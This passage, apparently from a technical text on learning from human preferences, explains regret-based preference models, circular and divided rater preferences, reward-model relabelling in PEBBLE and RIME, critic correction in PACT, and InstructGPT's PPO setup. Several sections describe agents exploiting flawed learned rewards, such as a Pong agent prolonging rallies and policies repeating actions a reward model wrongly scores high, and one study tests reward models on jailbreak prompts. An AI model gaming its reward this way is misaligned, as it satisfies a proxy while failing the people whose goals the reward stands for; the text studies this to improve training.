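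They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. In a task without chance events or discounting,

regret = V\*(start) − (R + V\*(end))

where R is the sum of rewards in the clip and V\* is the value function of the best policy. The probability of choosing the first clip is then the logistic function of the second clip's regret minus the first clip's. More generally, regret is the sum of the best policy's advantages over the clip with the sign reversed. The idea is close to COACH, which takes human feedback to be an advantage under the agent's current policy.

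Suppose that each step has a reward of −1 and that two clips both start five steps from the goal, so V\*(start) = −5. In one clip, the agent takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away. Its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other, it takes two steps away from the goal and ends seven steps away, with a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

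Using regret also solves the problem with the constant. Adding 2 to the reward for each step here would make wandering the best behaviour, so walking to the goal would have positive regret and the predicted answers would change. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function whose best policies are correct, while comparisons based on partial return sometimes don't.

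To find out which model describes people better, the researchers recruited online workers to judge pairs of clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost a small amount per move, depending on the road. The workers learned these rewards as dollar amounts and drove the van before judging 40 to 50 pairs each. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

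On held-out answers, the average loss was 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. The regret model clearly describes people's answers better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. A loss of 0.57 means the typical probability assigned to the actual answer was about 57%. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more.

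With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one, although the regret model usually still did slightly better. Some of the answers came from a second round of collection designed to help the partial-return model, which had done worse than random driving without them.

The regret model is harder to use. Calculating regret requires the best policy for every reward function tried during fitting, and Knox and colleagues could only approximate regret, on a small grid. The model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour. The delivery task was a fair test of that assumption because the researchers had designed it to make the best route hard to find from most positions. But the workers had learned the true rewards in advance, unlike people judging whether a chatbot's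 reply is helpful.

For language models, the two theories often predict the same preferences. Knox and colleagues point out that regret reduces to partial return if both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance events in the environment. Two complete replies to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. If the conversation continues, the replies stop before the end of the episode, and a rater may consider where the conversation is heading.

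If people judge by regret but the network is fitted as if they judged by partial return, its scores approximate the best policy's advantages rather than the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. Training on exact advantages would still work, since the best action in each state scores zero and all others score less. But small errors could make the total score around some loop positive, and an agent would then gain by repeating that loop forever.

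### Judging what comes next

A rater may consider the future without knowing the best policy. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes that people judge a clip by the reward within it plus the reward they expect afterward. It shows that an agent can infer a person's goals from such choices even if the person's expectations are wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same rule.

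*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses a version in which the expected future depends on the policy the rater is watching. A clip's total is its discounted reward plus an estimate, possibly inaccurate, of the Q-value of its last state and action under that policy. The rater only has to imagine the agent carrying on as it has been, which is less demanding than knowing the best behaviour. However, the study does not show that people judge this way, because a program generated all the preferences. The paper's algorithm trains a policy from these comparisons without a reward model.

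This rule can rank clips differently from regret when the clips start in different places. Suppose again that each step gives a reward of −1 and that both agents walk straight to the goal after their clips end. In the first clip, the agent starts ten steps away and takes two steps toward the goal. In the second, the agent starts two steps away, takes a step back and then returns. Ignoring discounting, the first clip's total is −2 − 8 = −10 and the second's is −2 − 2 = −4, so a rater who adds up present and future reward would almost always choose the second. The first clip is better by regret, because its regret is 0 and the second's is 2.

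The instructions given to raters may therefore affect which model fits their answers. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to ignore an agent's lucky starting position, which brings the answers closer to regret. Raters who didn't follow that instruction would give answers closer to the SP3O rule.

### Preferences that no score can reproduce

All of these models give each option a single number, so they imply that a person who usually prefers A to B and B to C also usually prefers A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that preferences can instead be circular when people judge different pairs on different qualities. Someone might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its tone and C over A for its brevity.

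If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when all three have the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair and has an average loss of 0.693, compared with 0.637 for correct predictions. The model can also fail when preferences aren't circular. If A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C equally often, the scores in each pair differ by 1, so the model predicts that A beats C 88.1% of the time and can't fit data with any other rate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts from the data and studies when scores that fit them exist, rather than assuming that they do.

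In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) cite psychological evidence of circular preferences as one reason to abandon Bradley-Terry. They also argue that Bradley-Terry can fit individual pairs too closely, especially when labels are wrong. Their method, SARA, sorts clips into a preferred and a non-preferred group, learns what the preferred group has in common and rewards behaviour for resembling it. When the researchers flipped labels in human datasets for simulated control tasks, SARA's results stayed stable with up to 20% of labels flipped, while some rival methods lost as much as 73% of their performance on particular datasets. With 40% flipped, every method got worse.

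This supports the complaint about wrong labels more than the one about circular preferences. SARA also gives behaviour a single number, so it cannot represent circular preferences either. To represent them, a method has to make a prediction for each pair, as in Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies.

Combined preferences can also be circular when every rater is consistent. If one rater ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, the same proportions as in the example above. The reward model would give all three replies the same score, although no rater considers them equally good.

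### Raters who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the answers but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the rater is. Its example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of the chatbot's users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which seriously disadvantages the minority who need it.

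For example, suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20. Mentioning it therefore benefits users by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units on average. But 80% of comparisons favour the reply that leaves it out, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives that reply a reward ln 4 (about 1.39) higher. This happens because each comparison records which reply a person prefers, but not how much they gain or lose from it.

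With more than two options, the fit ranks them by the Borda count from voting theory, which here is the average probability that an option beats the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to come up. The ranking can be wrong for some options even if the majority in every pair favours the one with the higher average benefit. Raters may also have a reason to lie, for example by voting against an option they like because it is a strong rival to their favourite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the result a hidden social welfare function, because the fit weighs people against each other by a rule that nobody chose. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem.

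The simple model has good defences. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local approximation to a complicated process, without claiming that human values are literally scalar or logistic. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves proved that, under mild conditions, the fitted model ranks options by average benefit if the differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every option. Ordinary inconsistency may be close to such noise, but the disagreement in the Pell Grant case is not, because it is lopsided and concentrated on one topic.

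Another of their theorems shows that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited answers, so replacing the Bradley-Terry model would not solve the problem. Giving strong preferences more weight isn't always desirable, since the system would favor whoever holds the most extreme views.

Asking raters to rank several replies could reveal disagreements that pairwise comparisons hide. If half of the raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone answered at random. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because the divided group gives only two of the six possible orders. More generally, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that anonymous pairwise answers can't identify hidden types of rater and that rankings of at least three replies are necessary.

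Numerical ratings can show how strongly people feel, and fitting them by least squares recovers average benefit if everyone uses the scale in the same way, which they may not. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes ratings and comparisons theoretically, allowing raters to stretch or compress the scale as long as they keep the right order on average. Comparisons had better guarantees when the distortion in ratings was extreme, but the provable advantage disappeared when bias and uncertainty were equally strong in both formats. The case for comparisons therefore depends on people being less biased when they compare than when they rate.

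Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest detecting the disagreement by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply. In one version, the network gives each reply a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the probability of preferring A to B is

Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means 1 apart and both standard deviations equal to 1, the probability is 76%. If both standard deviations are 3, it is 59%. This spread differs from disagreement within an ensemble, which should shrink as the networks see more data. The spread from hidden context remains, because it reflects differences in the answers themselves. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of this kind of model under particular assumptions about the distributions.

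They tested the idea on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The replies themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method thus detected the mixture even though the reward model had no labels showing which criterion the raters had used.

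They also used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, to measure how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one. The cautious versions in the table rank each reply by a score near the bottom of its predicted range, so a reply that some raters would strongly reject ranks low.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
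|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Set of possible scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Set of possible scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range did not help by itself, and both versions did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model until the researchers made the scores more cautious. The best version then roughly halved the standard model's rate of harmful choices, but agreement on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. These figures describe how reward models rank existing replies. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the cautious scores, so the test does not show how reliable the scores would be when a policy is trained to maximise them.

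## Training game and robot agents on a learned reward

### Why a changing reward is hard for the critic

Each new batch of comparisons changes the reward model, which makes some of the critic's predictions wrong. The critic predicts the sum of rewards over many future steps, so a small change in the reward for each step can change the correct prediction a lot.

Suppose a simulated robot hops on the spot and the reward model scores each step of hopping as 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, hopping forever has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Raters then see walking and prefer it, and the updated reward model scores hopping as 0. The correct value of hopping forever is now 0, but the critic still predicts 100.

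The critic is slow to correct this because its target for each state depends on its own prediction for the next state. After another hop, the TD error is 0 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1, even though the prediction is too high by 100. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction drops to 99.9. If all hopping states share the same prediction, each further update lowers it by 0.1%, and reaching 50 takes about 700 updates.

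Until then, the outdated values also distort the actor's updates. Say a step of walking now earns 0.5 and leads to a state for which the critic predicts 0, because the old reward model gave no reward for walking. The TD error for switching to walking is 0.5 + 0 − 100 = −99.5, compared with −1 for another hop, so the updates discourage walking far more than hopping.

A replay buffer makes the problem worse. It may hold thousands of hops with a stored reward of 1, and for each of these the TD error is 1 + 99 − 100 = 0, so training on them doesn't change the critic's estimate. If half of the stored hops have the old reward and half have the new one, the critic converges to a value of 50.

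Christiano and colleagues also tried the simplest way to avoid these problems, which is to collect every comparison at the start and then keep the reward model fixed. This produced the Pong agents that prolonged rallies without scoring, because the early reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the reward model can learn from its clips that missing the ball is bad, but the clips contain few examples of winning a point. An agent that maximises this partial reward gains nothing by ending a rally. Human error can't explain the result, because the experiment used 5,000 answers from a program with access to the true reward. The reward model therefore has to keep changing during training, and the actor-critic algorithm has to work with a changing reward.

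### The on-policy answer

An on-policy algorithm discards its data after each update, so every reward it learns from comes from a recent reward model. The critic still retains predictions learned from older rewards, but it no longer trains on those rewards. Christiano and colleagues used A2C and TRPO, which are both on-policy and so have this advantage. Similar methods had already worked in imitation learning, where the reward also changes during training.

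Their version of A2C ran 16 copies of a game and updated the networks after every five steps. Looking five steps ahead speeds up the critic's correction. In the hopping example, the error over five steps is 0.99⁵ × 100 − 100, or about −4.9, instead of −1.

TRPO relies on limiting each policy update to keep the agent exploring, but a policy that has settled on one behaviour rarely tries the alternatives that a new reward might favour. The researchers therefore gave the robot agents a small bonus for keeping their choices random, and left TRPO's other settings at values that work for ordinary rewards.

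They also removed clues that would have made the task too easy. Atari screens show the score, which a reward model could have learned to read, so they blacked out that part of the image in all seven games. In the racing game Enduro, they also covered the speedometer.

### Human answers and a program's answers

The experiments covered eight robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. They compared agents trained on human answers with agents trained on answers from a program that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. The benchmark was ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

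On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 answers nearly matched the benchmark, although training was less stable and results varied more between runs. With 1,400 answers from the program, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because the reward model assigns reward to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward. The agent then gets a signal earlier than it would from the true reward.

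Depending on the task, human answers were half as efficient as the program's, equally efficient, or somewhere in between. On the four-legged Ant robot, however, they were clearly better. The raters had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn to move. The hand-written reward contained a similar bonus, but it was less useful.

The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 answers from the program, agents matched or came close to the benchmark in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Q\*bert they eventually got near it, but learned more slowly. They never reached the benchmark in Space Invaders or Breakout, though they improved a lot and often passed the first level of Space Invaders.

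In most games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 5,500 from the program, or slightly worse. They often worked about as well as 3,300 from the program. The researchers list several possible causes for the gap, including contractors' mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and their uneven pace of work, which could concentrate many answers in a short period of the agent's development.

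Enduro was the exception, because the agent trained on human raters' answers beat the one trained on the game's true reward. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so the true reward gives it little to learn from, but the raters favoured any progress towards passing one.

Each result from human answers comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games. An author also supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks. Small differences between the results from human and program answers are therefore unreliable, but they do not affect the main finding that a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons can replace a reward function in these tasks.

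### Teaching a backflip

The method is most useful when no reward function exists. Christiano and colleagues taught the one-legged Hopper robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Meanwhile, the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. It multiplied a measure of backward rotation by a factor that increased with the robot's height and two other quantities. The robot trained on this function also flipped, but less elegantly.

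The researchers also trained a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars with about 1,300. The Enduro agent succeeded for much of each episode but faltered when the background changed. The researchers judged these comparisons themselves, and the evidence of success is video because there was no true reward to measure.

By then, human time no longer cost much more than computation. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage. Unlike an Atari game, a physical robot can't gather 70 hours of experience in the background at high speed, which gave researchers a reason to look for algorithms that reuse old data.

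### The off-policy answer

SAC reuses old data, but it is especially exposed to a changing reward. Its critic learns a Q-function by reducing the squared difference between Q(s, a) and a target:

target = r + γ[Q′(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′|s′)]

Here r is the reward stored in the replay buffer, a′ is an action that the current policy picks in the next state, and Q′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The term with α is the bonus for random choices. The actor then shifts towards actions with a high Q(s, a), again with a bonus for randomness. The reward affects the actor only through the critic, so outdated rewards in the buffer lead to a wrong Q-function and then to a wrong policy.

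*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) recomputes the rewards stored in the buffer, which solves the part of this problem that the buffer causes.

1. Explore: for the first 10,000 steps, the agent has no task and earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
2. Compare: the system pauses at regular intervals, shows the rater a batch of clip pairs and records the answers. For two of the walking and running tasks, this meant up to 140 pairs after every 20,000 steps.
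3. Fit: three reward models train on all the answers collected so far.
4. Relabel: the new reward model scores every step in the replay buffer, and these scores overwrite the stored rewards.
5. Train: SAC updates the critic and the actor from the relabelled buffer while the agent collects new experience, until the next batch of comparisons.

The exploration reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour in the buffer. A distance of 2 gives about 0.69 and a distance of 0.1 gives about −2.3, so the agent gets more reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. This makes its behaviour more varied, which gives the rater different behaviours to compare. The exploration data remain useful afterwards because relabelling replaces the exploration rewards with the learned ones.

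Relabelling requires no human time, because the reward model needs only the state and the action to calculate a reward, and the buffer stores both. In the hopping example, relabelling changes the reward of every stored hop from 1 to 0, which changes the TD error from 0 to −1. The critic's prediction is still 100 at first, and correcting it still takes hundreds of updates. But each update on a stored hop now lowers the prediction, and the critic can make these updates without any new steps in the environment.

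### How much PEBBLE improved on the earlier method

For comparison, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method of Christiano and colleagues with the newer algorithm PPO and called it Preference PPO. On three simulated locomotion tasks, a program gave PEBBLE 400, 700 or 1,400 answers and Preference PPO 1,400 or 2,100. PEBBLE uses SAC, which learns at a different speed from PPO even with a perfect reward, so the fairest test compares each method with its own algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE matched SAC with 1,400 answers, but Preference PPO did not match PPO even with 2,100.

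PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 answers per task. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to give 50,000 answers, so these results provide little evidence about training with real people.

Part of the improvement came from exploration alone, which also helped Preference PPO on two of the three locomotion tasks. To separate the effects, Lee and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with and without each component, using 1,400 answers. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding exploration sped up learning and improved the final result.

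The researchers then acted as raters themselves. They used 50 answers to teach the Hopper to do a backflip, compared with 900 in the earlier work, and 200 to teach the four-legged robot to wave a particular leg. They also found that an agent trained on the standard hand-written reward for walking got the maximum score while using only one leg. With 200 human answers, the agent learned to walk on both legs.

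Training worked less well when the raters had not built the system. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers gave a total of 400 answers to teach a simulated arm to open a window. PEBBLE performed poorly, while a method that started with a rough hand-written reward and improved it with the answers learned faster and succeeded more often. Each clip displayed its total reward as a hint, so the volunteers had more help than ordinary raters would.

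Relabelling is now the usual way to combine off-policy algorithms with learned rewards. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), for example, relabels every stored step whenever its reward model changes. It gets its preferences from a language model and learns with DQN, which has no separate actor and picks the action with the highest Q-value.

### How errors in the reward reach the critic

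Relabelling makes the stored rewards match the current reward model, but that model may be wrong. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on how far its errors can distort the Q-function.

Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one, and let Q and Q̂ be the Q-functions of the same policy under each. Suppose that the absolute difference between r̂ and r is at most d on average over the states and actions that this policy encounters. Each Q-value is the reward for one step plus the discounted Q-value of the next step, so the difference between the two Q-functions is

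Q̂(s, a) − Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) + γ × the average of [Q̂(s′, a′) − Q(s′, a′)]

Let e be the average absolute difference between Q̂ and Q along the policy's path. The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values. The next state and action are also on the policy's path, so their average difference is e as well. This gives

e ≤ d + γe, and therefore e ≤ d/(1 − γ)

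The second step requires the next state and action to follow the same distribution as the current ones. This holds exactly for a policy's long-run behaviour in a task that never ends, but only roughly for short episodes.

An average reward error of 0.05 therefore becomes a Q-error of at most 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.9, and at most 5 with 0.99. An error of 5 can matter even when the Q-values are around 100, because the actor depends on the differences between actions, which may be much smaller than 5. The bound also assumes that the critic estimates Q-values perfectly for the learned reward, whereas a real critic adds further error.

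The Q-error reaches this limit only if the reward errors all have the same sign. If every reward is 0.05 too high, every Q-value is 5 too high. This does no harm in a task of fixed length, but errors that favour some actions over others are dangerous. If the reward errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the typical error in the discounted sum is only about 0.35.

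### Why the bound does not protect a policy that moves

The average error d covers only what the current policy does, but the actor changes the policy. Suppose every step on the agent's current path earns 0.9 and the reward model is exactly right about all of them. Then d and the Q-error on that path are both 0. But the reward model gives a score of 1 to another action, which the agent has never taken and which earns nothing.

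The critic correctly predicts 90 for the agent's current behaviour. When the agent tries the new action and returns to its usual path, the TD error is 1 + 0.99 × 90 − 90 = 0.1, so the actor makes the action more likely. With the true reward, the error would have been −0.9. If the agent ends up repeating the action at every step, the critic will eventually predict a value of 100 for behaviour that is worth 0. The bound still holds, because d is now 1 and d/(1 − γ) is 100, but it is too large to be useful.

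New comparisons can correct an error in the reward model, but only after the agent has started to exploit it and a rater has seen the behavior. An actor that improves quickly has more opportunity to find such errors between batches of comparisons.

A reward model can also have a large d even though it predicts every comparison correctly. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS* that many ways of dividing a clip's reward among its steps fit the same answers, while the actor-critic algorithm needs a reward for each step. If the first step deserves all the credit and the reward model gives it to the last, the clip's total is still correct, but the actor reinforces the wrong action.

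Their solution uses the learned scores only for whole segments. The policy learns to imitate recorded segments, and each segment's weight grows exponentially with its estimated total advantage. With a scaling factor of 1, a segment with an advantage of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of 0. This method did better than established ones on simulated robot tasks. It learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and answers from an expert program, so the experiments don't show how it would handle human mistakes or an agent that keeps exploring.

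### Filtering out wrong answers

Wrong answers are one source of reward error. RIME, which builds on PEBBLE, tries to remove them before they affect the critic. Neural networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so RIME treats an answer as suspicious if it still has a high loss after some training.

Cheng and colleagues derive a threshold from this. If the reward model's loss on every correct answer is at most 0.1, it gives each one a probability of at least 90.5%. A wrong answer then has a probability of at most 9.5% and a loss of at least 2.35. In practice the model never fits this well, so RIME adjusts the threshold during training, starting with a higher one. It discards answers whose loss is above the threshold, except that when the reward model gives an answer a probability below 1 in 1,000, RIME trains on the opposite answer.

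RIME also changes how training begins. PEBBLE keeps the policy from the exploration phase but resets the critic, which then has to learn from a reward model fitted to a few unreliable answers. Cheng and colleagues found that this can erase what the agent learned while exploring. They first train the reward model to predict the exploration reward, so that it is consistent with the critic when the comparisons start and neither needs a reset. With 30% of the answers wrong, performance dropped less when the comparisons started and recovered faster.

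The table compares the two methods when a program gives the wrong answer at random. Scores on the first two tasks are out of 1,000, and scores on the last two are the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Answers | Method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| | | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Four-legged walking | 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
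| | | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93.1% | 21.6% | 17.8% |
| | | RIME | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% |
| Hammering | 20,000 | PEBBLE | 36.6% | 20.0% | 15.7% |
| | | RIME | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% |

RIME's filter helped most when 20% of the answers were wrong. At 30%, it made no difference to the four-legged robot and did worse than PEBBLE at hammering, although these results are averages of five runs that often varied widely. Doubling the number of answers recovered much of the lost performance and raised RIME's walking score at 30% from 493 to 741. Three other methods designed to learn from fewer answers mostly did worse than plain PEBBLE when some answers were wrong.

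At higher error rates, RIME performed poorly even with more answers. With 45% of answers wrong, its walking score was 164 after 1,000 answers and only 313 after 10,000. An error rate above 50% would be worse, because a filter that relies on the majority would treat the correct answers as mistakes.

### Human errors are not random

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME and PEBBLE with five students who had no background in robotics, telling them only that the Hopper should do backflips. Each student gave 100 answers for each system, without knowing which one had produced a clip. Almost 40% of their answers contradicted a hand-written backflip reward, but RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

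With 40% random errors, RIME failed on a simulated running task even with 10,000 answers. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that the students' answers contained more information than their error rate implies. The students may have erred mainly on pairs that were almost equally good, or had a different but reasonable idea of a good backflip. In either case, the hand-written reward is a poor measure of how many of their answers were mistakes.

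Errors that follow a pattern can also be harder to filter. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated raters whose mistakes depended on the clips. Some confused clips that looked alike, and others gave the wrong answer whenever the reward model was least certain. With 10% to 40% wrong answers, RIME's performance deteriorated significantly in some of these settings, and methods without a filter did better in most of them. There were exceptions, such as the two-legged robot, where RIME handled errors linked to large joint forces more easily than random ones.

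The filter's design explains why errors on close pairs get through. If the reward model gives each clip a 50% probability of being preferred, correct and wrong answers both have a loss of 0.69. In the experiments with 30% random errors, RIME's threshold settled at 0.97 for two-legged walking and 0.71 for the button task, so a wrong answer about an evenly matched pair would pass the filter in both tasks.

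### Critic errors on real robots

Critics can overestimate values even when the reward is correct. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this on a real robot arm in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Their robot learns from a reward for completing the task, without a reward model or comparisons between clips. A person watches the robot and takes over with a hand-held controller when it goes wrong. Each takeover implies a preference, because the person has rejected the robot's action and chosen another in the same state.

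The problem arises when a person rescues a failing attempt and it then succeeds. The critic passes the final reward back through the whole attempt, including the bad actions that made the rescue necessary. With the discount factor of 0.98 used here, an action 50 steps before the end gets 36% of the final reward whether it helped or not. The critic then overvalues the bad actions, and the actor repeats them.

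Their method, PACT, first looks for where the attempt went wrong. A small network trained on 20 demonstrations estimates how much of the task is complete, and a drop in this estimate before a takeover marks the start of a bad segment. PACT then compares the critic's values for the robot's action and the person's action at the takeover. If the critic gives 0.5 to the robot's action and 0.4 to the person's, its ranking contradicts the person's preference, so PACT subtracts the difference of 0.1 from the critic's target for the last step of the bad segment. It subtracts less for earlier steps, down to 0.005 for the first. If the critic already ranks the person's action higher, the targets stay the same. A separate term in the actor's loss moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

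Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL, the actor-critic system it extends. For the bad segments of successful attempts, they took the critic's prediction and subtracted the discounted reward that actually followed. A positive number in the table means the critic overestimated that reward.

| Task | Critic error, HIL-SERL | Critic error, PACT | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
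| Press a toaster handle | +0.029 | −0.042 | 85% | 95% |
| Insert a block | +0.114 | −0.061 | 73% | 90% |
| Pick up a toy banana | +0.019 | −0.107 | 67% | 95% |
| Move a toy eggplant to a plate | +0.054 | −0.146 | 55% | 70% |
| Move a part between pegs | +0.060 | −0.152 | 10% | 62.5% |

HIL-SERL's critic overestimated on all five tasks. PACT's critic underestimated on all five, and its error was larger in magnitude on four of them. But these errors were measured against the reward that followed, which a person had stepped in to secure. The robot would have earned less on its own, so the correction should produce some underestimation. The measurements therefore show that PACT removes the overestimation, but not that its values are accurate. Liu and colleagues describe the correction as a push in the right direction rather than a precise value for each step.

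The robots' average success rate rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, and the share of training steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. On the block task, the success rate after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method, 80% without the extra term for the actor, and 60% without the correction to the critic. Most of the gain on that task therefore came from correcting the critic.

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats takeovers as preferences, but uses them only to guide the actor, without changing the critic's targets. The guidance is stronger when the critic rates the person's action further above the one the current policy would take, so the robot can stop copying the person once it has found something better. On three real tasks, including pressing a bell and moving a sandbag, the method learned faster and needed less human intervention than earlier methods. But if the critic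 overvalued the robot's own actions, the guidance would weaken in the situations where the robot needs it most.

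## Training language models on a learned reward with PPO

### Text as states and actions

A language model is already a policy, because it gives a probability for every token (a word or part of one) that it could write next. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the prefix gives the next state, so the environment is deterministic. The episode ends when the model generates a special end token.

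The reward model scores only the finished reply, so every token before the last receives zero reward. The discount factor is usually 1, so the value of a prefix is the average score the current policy would get by completing it. An accurate critic could therefore show which tokens in a 500-token reply raised or lowered the expected score.

### The InstructGPT pipeline

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of 2022 set the pattern for much of the later work. Its pipeline had three steps.

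1. Imitate: people wrote replies to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them.
2. Fit: raters ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the pairwise choices that these rankings imply.
3. Reinforce: PPO trained the model from the first step to score highly on the reward model.

Raters preferred the replies of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

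The third step needs four networks:

- The policy writes the replies, and PPO trains it.
- The critic predicts the remaining reward at every prefix, and it trains alongside the policy.
- The reward model scores finished replies and stays fixed.
- The reference policy is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning.

Each of these networks can be as large as the policy. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, consider this a major drawback of PPO, which has to train two large networks and run two more.

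In the basic pipeline, raters add no comparisons during the third step, so the reward model stays the same while the critic learns from it. This avoids the problem in the game and robot experiments, where changes to the reward model made the critic's predictions outdated. But nobody corrects the reward model when the policy starts writing replies unlike those the raters compared.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

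PPO for language models subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token:

penalty = β ln(π(token) / π_ref(token))

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is 1.22 times as likely as the reference to choose the token, the logarithm is 0.2, and β = 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.02. If the policy chooses a token that it makes less likely than the reference does, the logarithm is negative and the token earns a small bonus. The logarithm averaged over the policy's choices equals the KL divergence from the reference, so the average penalty is never negative.

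The penalty keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on, and stops the policy from putting all its probability on one high-scoring reply. A later section covers whether the penalty also prevents over-optimisation.

For whole replies, the training objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence. The policy that maximises it has an exact formula:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

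where r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for the score, which gives r = β ln(π\*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π\*.

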